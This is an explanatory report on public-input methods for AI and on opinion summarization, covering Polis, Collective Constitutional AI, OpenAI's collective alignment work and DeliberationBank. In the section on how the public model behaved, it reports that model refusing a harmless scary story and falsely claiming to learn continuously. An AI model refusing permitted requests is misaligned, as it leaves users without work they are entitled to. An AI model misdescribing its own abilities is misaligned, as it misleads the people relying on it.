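Moats and Tseng followed the same consultation day by day. The software found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Participants did not submit many statements that were simply for or against Uber until after the software had found two groups. Moats and Tseng suspect that seeing two camps encouraged people to think in those terms, although they accept that the votes may already have been polarizing. The convener's question, which invited a yes or no, could have had the same effect.

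Merging groups can also hide a minority. Suppose 600 of the charity's supporters prefer the hospital and 100 want to save the money for emergencies, and the software puts all 700 in one group. If 90 per cent of the hospital's supporters agree with a statement and 90 per cent of the savers reject it, the report will show 79 per cent agreement in the combined group. That looks like solid support, and readers would have no reason to suspect that most of the savers disagreed. If the savers had been in their own group, their disagreement would have kept the statement from counting as a consensus.

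### Which statements represent the participants

A convener with hundreds of statements will usually pass only a handful to decision makers. The simplest way to choose them is to list those with the highest share of agreement. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that this can shut out a very large minority. If 51 per cent of people agree with one set of statements and 49 per cent with another, only the first set will make the list. To correct for this, Polis also lists the statements that distinguish each opinion group, but how well this works depends on how well it groups people.

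*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) reports a randomized trial, with a nationally representative sample, of three ways to select statements for a summary. One was the Polis method, and another came from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. The social-choice method aimed to portray every perspective, much like the proportional slates that Fish and colleagues designed. The third method aimed to keep statements within a perspective from contradicting one another. When participants judged how well each summary represented their concerns, the social-choice summaries consistently did better than the Polis ones.

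The praise for AI facilitators in group chats showed that people can feel represented when they are not. But Venkat's participants were judging whether a summary contained their concerns, which they could check by reading it. The trial is therefore good evidence that Polis's own summary leaves out concerns that matter to people and that another selection from the same votes can include them. Venkat adds that the social-choice method still needs theoretical work before it is ready for real consultations.

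### Checking the result from outside

The best defence of Polis is that outsiders can find these problems. Its code is public, and conveners can publish every anonymised vote, every statement and whether the moderator accepted it. Gelauff used this openness to work out the priority formula and count rejected statements. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can do the same for a Habermas Machine session without the opinions and drafts behind it. Each shared statement in a Polis report also appears in the words of the participant or convener who wrote it, with a count of who agreed, so readers don't have to guess where it came from.

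Outsiders can also draw up their own summaries. *UberX 自用車載客*, a web page that uses data from the 2015 consultation, lets anyone select representative statements with any of eleven voting rules. It shows the percentage of participants who agreed with at least one statement in each selection. A taxi driver who thought the official summary was unfair could check whether another rule would have included drivers' concerns.

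This safeguard has gaps. The published files contain the final opinion groups but not the steps that led to them, so Gelauff could not reproduce the groups. The files also rarely record when a moderator accepted or rejected a statement, and they do not link a reworded statement to the original. Gelauff recommends that conveners run their own analysis after voting ends. That would avoid the effects of vote order, but it would also let a convener try several methods and publish the most convenient result. Conveners could prevent this by announcing their method before the vote.

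Checking also takes skill and time, which most participants don't have. The software doesn't notify a supporter of the charity when the convener rejects their statement. They could find out from the data file, but only if the convener had published it and they knew it existed.

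## Collective Constitutional AI: a public constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, used Polis to ask members of the American public what rules a chatbot should follow. Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method guided by a list of written principles called a constitution. Employees had compiled Claude's constitution, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into technology, the company turned the public's votes into a second constitution and trained a model on it. Huang, Liao and colleagues, who ran the project, describe the model in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) as the first language model, to their knowledge, trained on principles collected from the public.

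In this project, staff made choices at every stage between the Polis votes and the finished model, and they published most of those choices.

### Who took part

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. It could not match them on race because its tools did not track race.

Staff also screened people for familiarity with AI, accepting only those who said they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But that is a much easier criterion to meet than having recently both read about it and discussed it. People who passed the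 filter were probably more interested in technology than others of the same age and income, so matching the sample on those characteristics doesn't correct for it.

The web page invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and told them they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. Participants could add a statement only after 30 votes and could finish after 40. The 30-vote minimum reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also meant that only patient people could write statements. Participants voted alone, without discussion, so nobody could dominate anyone else. But they had no occasion to reconsider an opinion they held mainly because their friends admired it. Huang and colleagues accept that discussion might have produced "a more reflective public voice".

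Polis found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people, but these total 1,094, 92 more than the 1,002 who took part. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the company's own account, notes in a caption that the figure showing the groups uses raw data from before staff removed invalid participants and statements, which may explain the difference. The voting figures support this explanation, because 38,252 votes at the reported average of 34 per person imply about 1,125 voters. The true group sizes are probably close to the published ones, since Anthropic describes the final numbers as only slightly different.

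### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Before voting began, staff wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a usable one looked like. They adapted seven from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

The published lists suggest that the seeds mattered more than that. At least nine of the 21 reappear in the public constitution, almost word for word or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. One seed was that the AI should respect the human rights to freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. Anthropic cites the resulting principle as an example of a public principle similar to its own, but staff had taken the seed from Anthropic's constitution. Participants were free to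 reject it, and might have proposed something like it anyway. Still, seeds of this kind account for some of the roughly 50 per cent overlap the researchers found between the two constitutions.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and moderation removed about three quarters of them, leaving 275. Gelauff found much lower rejection rates, of 14 and 30 per cent, in typical Polis conversations. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria it had set with Anthropic in advance. Many of the removed statements were duplicates or nonsense, but others expressed real opinions. Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. They also removed a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records. Participants could therefore influence how a chatbot answers, but not who may use it or what else a company should build.

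To decide how many statements to keep, staff counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and found 95. They then ranked the public's statements by how widely the two opinion groups accepted them, and worked down the list until they had 95 ideas. They thought training was more likely to succeed if the two constitutions were similar in length and density. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that the number of ideas in the company's document determined how much of the public's opinion was included.

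Three members of staff then merged statements that made the same point, such as three about racism and sexism, and settled disagreements by consensus. Otherwise an idea might have counted several times just because participants hadn't seen that someone else had already submitted it. But repetition can also show that many people care about something, and Anthropic's own constitution is repetitive, using the word "harmless" six times. Anthropic was not sure that it had made the right choice.

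Finally, staff turned the 95 ideas into 75 principles worded to suit the training method. In Constitutional AI, a grader model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle. Its choices train a preference model, which then rewards the chatbot for similar answers. Each principle therefore has to be worded as a comparison, usually in the form "Choose the response that…". This weakened some of the public's demands. One participant wrote that AI should "never control humans", while the principle in the constitution is to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". If both answers are controlling, the less controlling one satisfies the principle.

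### How group-aware consensus works

Staff ranked the statements by their group-aware consensus scores from Polis. For a statement s and two groups, A and B, the score is

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s),

where each term is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of the group agrees. The score is 1 if everyone in both groups agrees and 0 if nobody in one of them does. Across the 275 statements the median was 0.70. Keeping 95 ideas put the threshold at 0.723, so more than half of the statements fell short.

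Suppose two statements each have the support of about 86 per cent of participants:

| | Larger group (708) | Smaller group (386) | Everyone | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even support | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |
| Uneven support | 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | Excluded |

A simple count of votes would treat the two statements alike. Multiplying the groups' figures lowers the score when support is uneven, so the larger group can't get a statement adopted if too many people in the smaller group reject it. This protects the smaller group more than majority rule does.

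However, statements near the threshold could easily have passed or failed by chance. The 38,252 votes were spread over 275 statements, an average of no more than 139 each, or about 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. With so few votes, the margin of error on a score of 0.74 is about 0.1 in either direction. A different sample of the same public might have excluded the statement with even support and included the other.

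The protection also depends on how the software groups people. If 60 horror fans in the larger group of 708 voted against the statement that AI should not be scary, they would lower that group's agreement by at most 8.5 percentage points. If everyone else in the group agreed, along with 86 per cent of the smaller group, the score would be 0.915 × 0.86 = 0.79 and the statement would be included. If the software put the same 60 people in their own group, the score would fall to about zero.

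Larger minorities face the same problem. If everyone else agrees, blocking a statement takes 107 dissenters when they all belong to the smaller group and 197 when they all belong to the larger one. If 107 dissenters are spread evenly across both groups, the statement scores 0.81 and they can't block it. The proportional veto core doesn't have this weakness, because a large enough coalition can block a statement whether or not software has identified it as a group. Since the number of groups in Polis can depend on the order in which votes arrive, a minority's protection may depend on that order too.

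### What the constitution leaves out

Huang and colleagues give examples of failed statements in an appendix. Four had little support overall: that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, that it should not give advice, that it should be an ordained minister, and that it should have emotion. Two others failed because the opinion groups did not both accept them. One was that the AI should prioritize the common good over individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare.

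This familiar political disagreement matters for a chatbot that answers questions about vaccination or taxes. But both statements were seeds, so participants were responding to a conflict that staff had introduced. The appendix doesn't give the votes, so describing one group as collectivist and the other as individualist would be a guess.

Staff had tagged eight of the 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, and only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the constitution. The other seven include statements on protecting free speech even when content is offensive, putting marginalized communities first, correcting historical injustices and supporting democracy.

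The score favors statements that every group accepts, so it tends to exclude whatever the groups disagree about. Some of the remaining principles in the public constitution, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or has "the most good qualities", are so bland that a grader model could interpret them in almost any way. Others are more useful, such as the principles that the AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, admit its flaws and not judge users. Accessibility had no close equivalent in Anthropic's constitution, so the consultation added something that employees had missed.

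Huang and colleagues interpret the lack of conflict more optimistically. They measured how divided people were on each statement with a polarization index,

PI = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|,

which is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when votes split evenly. The median was 0.25, and the researchers suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. But the index ignores the opinion groups. If nobody passes, both statements in the example above score 0.28, even though nearly a third of the smaller group rejects one of them. It is also easier to agree that an AI should be fair than to agree on what is fair. The researchers acknowledge this too, noting that people may share a principle and still disagree about how to apply it.

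Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) mentions two opinion groups and a high degree of consensus. It does not give the votes for each principle, list the statements that failed or explain what divided the groups. It also leaves out the seed statements, so readers will assume that the company's principles came from the public.

The research paper includes the seed statements and a figure showing the statements that most distinguished each group. The team also released the anonymized votes, its code and a table of merged statements. The table has at least one error, since it lists two statements about asking users for clarification next to the principle about accepting people of different races, ages and religions.

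Even with these records, it is hard to tell whether status affected the result. Staff chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. It is therefore unclear whether people with more education or money wrote more of the statements that were kept.

### How the public's model behaved

To find out whether the new constitution made a difference, the researchers trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small version of Claude. One used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the data, the settings and the random seed. These are their scores on general knowledge and language (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K), along with ratings by people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer:

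| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0 | 22 |

The models were equally capable. Anthropic also describes them as equally harmless, but Huang and colleagues report a difference of 22 Elo points, which is barely statistically significant. The difference is small, since on the usual Elo scale people would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 per cent of the time.

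The clearest improvement was on BBQ, a test of social bias. It asks questions about short texts that don't contain enough information to answer them, then checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions, especially on disability and physical appearance. The principle about accessibility may explain part of the improvement on disability. However, all nine results come from the same pair of models, so they are not independent.

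The public model did worse on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. Its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably due to the principles about being unbiased. They don't report how often each model declined.

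This looks like blandness, because the model moved away from all the political groups. The same caution might also explain the improvement on BBQ, since a model that more often answers that it can't tell will give stereotyped answers less often.

But participants had asked for an AI that presents all sides and keeps to facts rather than opinions. If the model declined to take sides on abortion, it was doing what they wanted, yet this would still lower its OpinionQA score. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model failed to follow the public's wishes. A better test would be to show participants the model's answers and ask whether this was what they had meant.

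The model with the public constitution was also less evasive on other subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution replied that it had no view. It answered yes when asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, while the other model changed the subject. On climate change, it first said it did not make judgments, then reported the scientific consensus. The public constitution seems to have made the model more reserved about political opinions and more direct about facts and obvious harms. These examples are only illustrations, because the researchers wrote some prompts to bring out differences.

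Some answers show that the principles guided the public model only roughly. It refused to tell a very scary story about death, while the other model told one. The researchers connect the refusal to the principle of choosing the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed to be learning continuously and getting smarter, which fits a principle about learning from mistakes but conflicts with several about honesty. Huang and colleagues did not specify which principles should take priority, and they list this as a limitation.

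Public support for a constitution doesn't guarantee that a model trained on it will represent all parts of the public equally well. Anthropic reports that both models' answers resembled those of liberals slightly more than those of conservatives. This slant may come from earlier training, because both models had learned from the same text and human feedback before the constitutions were introduced.

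Anthropic decided what to use from the principles the public proposed and voted on in 2023. The public model remained an experiment, and at the time Claude still used the constitution that employees had put together. In 2024 Anthropic added one idea from the consultation, a principle about people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it published a new and much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude.

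### Public input at OpenAI

OpenAI has used public input to revise an existing document, its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec or propose rules for it.

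Concrete answers avoid one weakness of the 2023 project, since people who agree that an AI should be fair may find that they prefer different answers. But OpenAI had more control over the agenda, because it chose the prompts and used AI models to write the answers.

The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's models, rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it seems, because some of it may come from the model's training rather than from the document. OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted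 the Model Spec.

To turn the disagreements into proposals, the team had an AI model suggest changes and test whether they brought its rankings closer to the public's. A researcher also read people's explanations and drafted changes by hand. In an internal review, staff weighed proposals from both methods against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants had not considered. The team did not check with participants that the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It also focused on preferences that people shared, left disagreement among them for later research, and used no equivalent of group-aware consensus to protect a minority.

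OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the project, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The adopted change clarified that models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had better safeguards.

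OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is easy to defend. Participants judged single answers, and a message that seems harmless when one person requests it can be dangerous when a campaign sends a million versions. But OpenAI had designed the survey that way, and then gave the responses less weight because of this limitation. If the survey had described the risk of mass targeting, it would have shown whether participants still wanted tailored content.

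OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the new wording on broad audiences and still forbids tailored persuasion. Readers would have to find a separate announcement to learn that the wording came from a public survey and that many of the people surveyed wanted to go further. OpenAI has been open about who makes the final decision. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, staff from across the company approve the final updates, and public feedback is one of several things they consider.

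The company has since published a more detailed record of what participants disagreed about. Participants had ranked answers and rated criteria for a good answer, and they could also write their own criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released these criteria in two versions. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including many that contradict each other. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. It is meant for studying models' behaviour and does not set rules for them.

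Comparing the two versions shows how a summary can become bland. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full version includes one request for a clear moral objection to discrimination and another for a neutral tone that doesn't scold the manager. The core version includes neither, though both had positive ratings. It tells the model to warn about legal risks and challenge stereotypes, but doesn't specify whether the model should condemn the manager's request. For a question about universal basic income, the core version keeps a request to present both sides and drops one for a clear, one-sided position.

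Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. The process was also less likely to detect wide support for original ideas, because only the person who wrote a criterion could rate it. However, the full version is public, so readers can see what the core version leaves out.

The researchers also tested how well each version predicted people's preferences, and both matched individual choices a little over 60 per cent of the time. But this test was unlikely to detect whether anything important was lost when they removed the conflicting criteria. For each prompt, people ranked the answer that earlier participants had liked best and two rewrites of it, so an answer that only a minority preferred would rarely have been among the three.

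## AI summaries of thousands of opinions

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it invites the public to comment. The comments and the agency's replies form the record that has to support the final rule. Agencies often receive more comments than their staff can read in time, and *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are starting to use language models to sort them. An official may then see only what the model produces. Members of a Habermas Machine group can object to a draft that leaves them out, but people who send a comment to an agency may never see the summary.

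### How DeliberationBank scores a summary

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing such summaries. They asked 3,000 Americans for written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Half of the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The others were open, such as how AI has changed people's lives.

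Five language models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote down their own opinion and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective (the measure of representativeness), how informative it was, how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. Because these raters had not written any of the opinions being summarized, their ratings measure how well the summary suits people with their views, not whether a model used what they wrote.

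The researchers then trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and estimates how that person would rate the summary on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale also covers comparisons between pairs of summaries, so one point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125.

The researchers used this judge to score summaries by 18 models against every opinion that went into them. Averaged over all four ratings, the scores ranged from 0.622 (about 4.0 on the raters' scale) for GPT-5-mini down to 0.550 (about 3.4) for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

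### The gap between minority and other opinions

To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about AI's effect on people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. They put those who answered yes in the minority group and those who answered no or weren't sure in the other group.

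People can be wrong about what others think, so in addition to using self-reports, the researchers had software compare the meanings of the opinions and flag those least like the others. They did this for all ten original questions, and repeated the comparison with opinions picked at random.

| Who counted as the minority | Gap in representativeness | In points on the raters' scale |
|---|---|---|
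| Self-reported, tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-reported, AI's effect on life | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Unusual opinions, ten questions | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Random opinions, ten questions | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Every model represented minority opinions less well. For unusual opinions, the gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models, so choosing a better model made little difference. The average gap is 34 times as large as the gap for randomly selected opinions, a ratio the researchers emphasize. Because random selection should produce a gap close to zero, the ratio shows that the gap is not due to chance, but it is a poor measure of how serious the gap is.

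A lower score also doesn't prove that a summary left anything out. If 80 per cent of people oppose a tariff and the summary accurately reports this, the other 20 per cent will probably feel that it reflects their views less. A better test would check whether each view gets space in proportion to its support, as the minority weights for the Habermas Machine did. Zhu and colleagues asked the models for an overall summary without mentioning minority views, so the gap describes only what models do by default.

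The study's introduction lists sensitivity to input order among its findings, but a test reported in an appendix found that an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. In that test, GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model summarized 500 or 1,000 opinions.

Order has mattered in other settings. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarize European Parliament debates and found that the models systematically left out speeches from the middle. Order may have mattered for the debates but not for the 1,000 short opinions because a debate summary has to attribute arguments to particular speakers, whereas an opinion summary mostly merges them.

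### How far to trust the automated judge

DeliberationJudge's predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with ratings it had not seen in training, so they account for a little under a quarter of the variation in those ratings. The best general-purpose language model that the researchers tried without examples reached only about 0.20. No judge could reach 1, because two people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently.

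A judge this imprecise predicts one person's reaction poorly. It is more useful for comparing large groups, because random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions. Systematic errors remain, so if the judge gives low scores to any opinion with unfamiliar wording, people with unusual views will seem worse represented than they are.

The judge is also weak at comparing models on representativeness. When it ranked the five models that human raters had assessed, its ranking correlated with theirs at 0.60. With only five models, a random order would correlate at least that strongly about one time in six.

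On two questions outside the original ten, about phones in schools and flexible work, the correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20, and for informativeness from 0.44 to 0.05. The minority results avoid this problem because they used questions the judge was trained on, but an agency could not rely on the judge for a new regulation.

All 4,500 raters wrote an opinion and rated a summary, so the researchers could check the gap without the judge by comparing the actual ratings of people with unusual opinions to everyone else's. Until someone does this, the direction of the gap is more credible than its size.

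### Have newer models closed the gap?

The newest models in the study date from 2025. No published study seems to have repeated the minority comparison on 2026 models, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Using larger models may not be enough to close it. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) tested 13 language models on news, tweets and reviews, and found that most over-represented some groups. Larger models were fairer in some model families, but not consistently in others.

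Najera and colleagues tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,260 public comments about a proposal to change which foods shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. The models' labels for whether a comment supported or opposed the proposal matched human labels 93 to 96 per cent of the time.

The models agreed much less about people's reasons. When they named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4 per cent of comments, even with similar labels grouped together. For 78 per cent, they gave three or four different answers. One convenience store worker objected that a rule on minimum stock would make fresh food spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden", while Gemini labelled it "inventory waste". Both labels are reasonable, but an official who saw only the first might not realise that the worker was concerned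 about spoiled food.

Giving the models a list of 17 categories written by nutrition experts raised full agreement to 30 per cent. Even with the list, the models chose the same category as a human between 41 and 70 per cent of the time, with Gemini matching most often. A recent model may therefore count each side correctly and still leave out a minority's argument.

### Why some opinions disappear

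The simplest reason a summary can fail to explain a minority opinion is lack of space. Suppose 1,000 supporters tell a charity how to spend its money, and 20 want to save it for emergencies. In a 300-word summary, their proportional share would be six words, enough to mention the idea but not to explain it.

Repetition is another cause, because a model that treats frequent points as important will favour common opinions. That is reasonable when the aim is to measure support, but it also gives extra weight to a campaign that persuades 400 people to send the same letter. Frequency is a poor guide to which facts matter, because an important fact may come from only one person, such as the nursery assistant who warned that the food bank will run out of money in March.

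Zhu and colleagues think the gap was larger for tariffs than for AI because fewer people on the tariff question said they were in the minority. The kind of question may also matter, since opinions on tariffs contradict each other, while one person's experience of AI can be added to another's.

The wording of an opinion can also affect whether it appears in a summary, regardless of its content. The clearest evidence comes from older software that builds a summary by selecting whole posts. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (Keswani and Celis, 2020) tested seven such programs on posts in African-American English and in the English of white Americans. In short summaries, most of the programs underrepresented African-American English, even when it made up half of the original collection. Keswani and Celis suggest that this happens because many programs score posts by how often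 their words occur, and vocabulary and length differ between dialects.

### Does writing style carry status into the summary?

The gap in DeliberationBank concerns minority opinions rather than status. Evidence about dialect and language is more relevant to status because people often judge one another's standing by how they speak and write.

In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) gave seven models sets of 90 tweets, 30 each in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned English and white-aligned English. When one group's tweets came first, the summaries tended to resemble that group's tweets most. When the tweets were in mixed order, the summaries resembled each group's tweets nearly equally on average.

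The order of the tweets hardly affected Claude 3 Opus, the most advanced model tested, but its summaries had a small, consistent slant. In all four orders, they resembled the white-aligned tweets most and the African-American ones least. With mixed tweets, the similarity scores were 0.37 for the white-aligned tweets and 0.32 for the African-American ones. The measure may account for part of this gap, because a summary in standard English will probably score as more similar to a tweet in standard English, even if it covers every tweet's content equally well.

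Competition for space can't be the only cause of such differences, because they also appear when each summary covers a single person. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared summaries of life-story interviews with the interviews themselves. One small Llama model's summaries stayed closer in meaning to the interviews of white men than to those of Black men and women. A slightly larger one did better for white men than for white women. In the European Parliament debates, Cunningham and colleagues found that summaries were less faithful to those who did not speak in English.

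Models may also favour an official style. *DOCKET* (2026) had language models write comments on proposed US regulations and compared them with real ones. About 60 per cent of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's. Personal experience made up 0.8 per cent of the models' claims and 5.8 per cent of people's. The models' comments agreed most with those from government and industry, which also use this procedural style. The study tested how models write comments, not how they summarize them, but if they have the same habits when summarizing, a lawyer's point about procedure will be more likely to stay in the summary than a shop worker's story.

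There seems to be no direct evidence on whether a writer's education or skill affects which opinions reach the summary. Researchers could test the effect of fluency by writing each opinion in a set in two versions, one fluent and one clumsy, with the same content. They would add one version or the other to the same pile of opinions and count how often its point reached the summary. If the fluent versions' points did so more often, fluent writers would have an advantage, as the laundering claim predicts.

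### Does the text say anything definite?

A group statement can represent everyone and still be too vague to act on. *Habermolt*, the platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, provides a way to measure this. Its agents write and rank possible group statements, and the Schulze rule picks the winner from those rankings. The developers compared the winners from ten deliberations with statements from nine other methods.

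AI judges scored each statement for actionability, from 1 to 5. "We must prioritise ethical AI" scores 1 because it names a value but no action. A statement that AI companies should publish information about their training data scores 3. Adding a 30-day deadline and an annual independent audit raises it to 4. A statement that scores 5 reads like part of a law.

For representativeness, a judge read an agent's profile and opinion, then chose between the statement and a baseline that one model had written from all the opinions. The score is the percentage of these comparisons that the statement won. These are the results for three of the methods, from a GPT judge and a Claude judge:

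| Method | Representativeness, GPT / Claude | Actionability, GPT / Claude |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the statement (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be concrete | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

The developers conclude that there is a trade-off between representativeness and actionability, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline will lose some support. That is plausible, but the evidence depends heavily on which model judges the statements. With GPT as the judge, the concrete statements lost to the baseline about three quarters of the time, while with Claude as the judge they won 87 per cent of the time and were rated nearly as representative as the agents' own statements. The developers' main chart averages the two judges, which hides this disagreement.

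The evidence of blandness is stronger. Nine of the ten methods averaged 2.3 or less with both judges, including the baseline, which already had instructions to write a specific statement. The only method that scored much higher used instructions to name mechanisms, institutions or actions. Those instructions are close to the judges' scoring criteria, which explains part of the method's advantage.

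A definite statement can also be unfair. The instruction to be concrete meant that statements had to take a position that the majority supports, so a statement could score highly while ignoring everyone else.

No human users rated these statements. A high representativeness score means that one AI rated the text as a good match for another AI's record of a person. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted opinions through the platform's own agents had ever revised one. One user who objected to an agent's expert prose wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying". Having an AI write for everyone may hide differences in writing skill, but people may then fail to recognize their own opinions.

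### Which remedies work

Asking a model to be fair may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues told their models to give equal attention to all speakers, and it made no difference. They got better results by having a model first summarize each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, with two or three quotations, and then combine these short summaries into one. This significantly reduced the effect of speaking order for all five models, but differences between parties and languages remained. The model also still had to choose what to cut when it combined the summaries.

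Keswani and Celis improved the older programs by adding a small set of posts in varied dialects to guide the selection. This made the summaries more diverse without anyone having to label the dialect of every post.

Quoting people directly avoids rewording their opinions. Hafid and colleagues studied ways to select opinions, counting a person as unrepresented if they approved of none of the chosen ones. On divisive questions about protest, five opinions picked at random left more than 20 per cent of people unrepresented. Choosing the opinions with the most approval did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse, because popular opinions often appeal to the same people. Rules that guarantee proportional representation did much better when only two or three opinions could be chosen.

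These rules require data on who approves of which opinion, which comments sent to an agency don't include. Remesh, the platform that supplied the data, asks people to vote on a few opinions and predicts their other votes. Some people who count as represented may therefore never have seen the opinion that represents them. The results held up on a second dataset with no missing votes.

Najera and colleagues propose using several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. In a trial, one person labelled 40 comments, then changed 21 of those labels after seeing the models' labels. Nine of the new labels gave interpretations that neither the person nor the models had given at first. But a trial with one person can't show that officials would get a better report from this method.

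Reporting numbers would help readers see how much support each view has. Zhu and colleagues told their models to give any statistics as percentages, but none of their four ratings measures whether the percentages are correct. An agency would do better to have a model classify every comment as for or against and then count the results, since recent models classify comments this way accurately.

Links from each sentence to the original opinions would let readers check what a summary includes, but not what it leaves out. To show what was left out, an agency could list the opinions that no sentence draws on, or publish a short dissent beside the summary. A dissent would give the charity's 20 savers a paragraph to explain their view instead of six words. None of these experiments tested links or published dissents, so the results can't show whether officials would read them.
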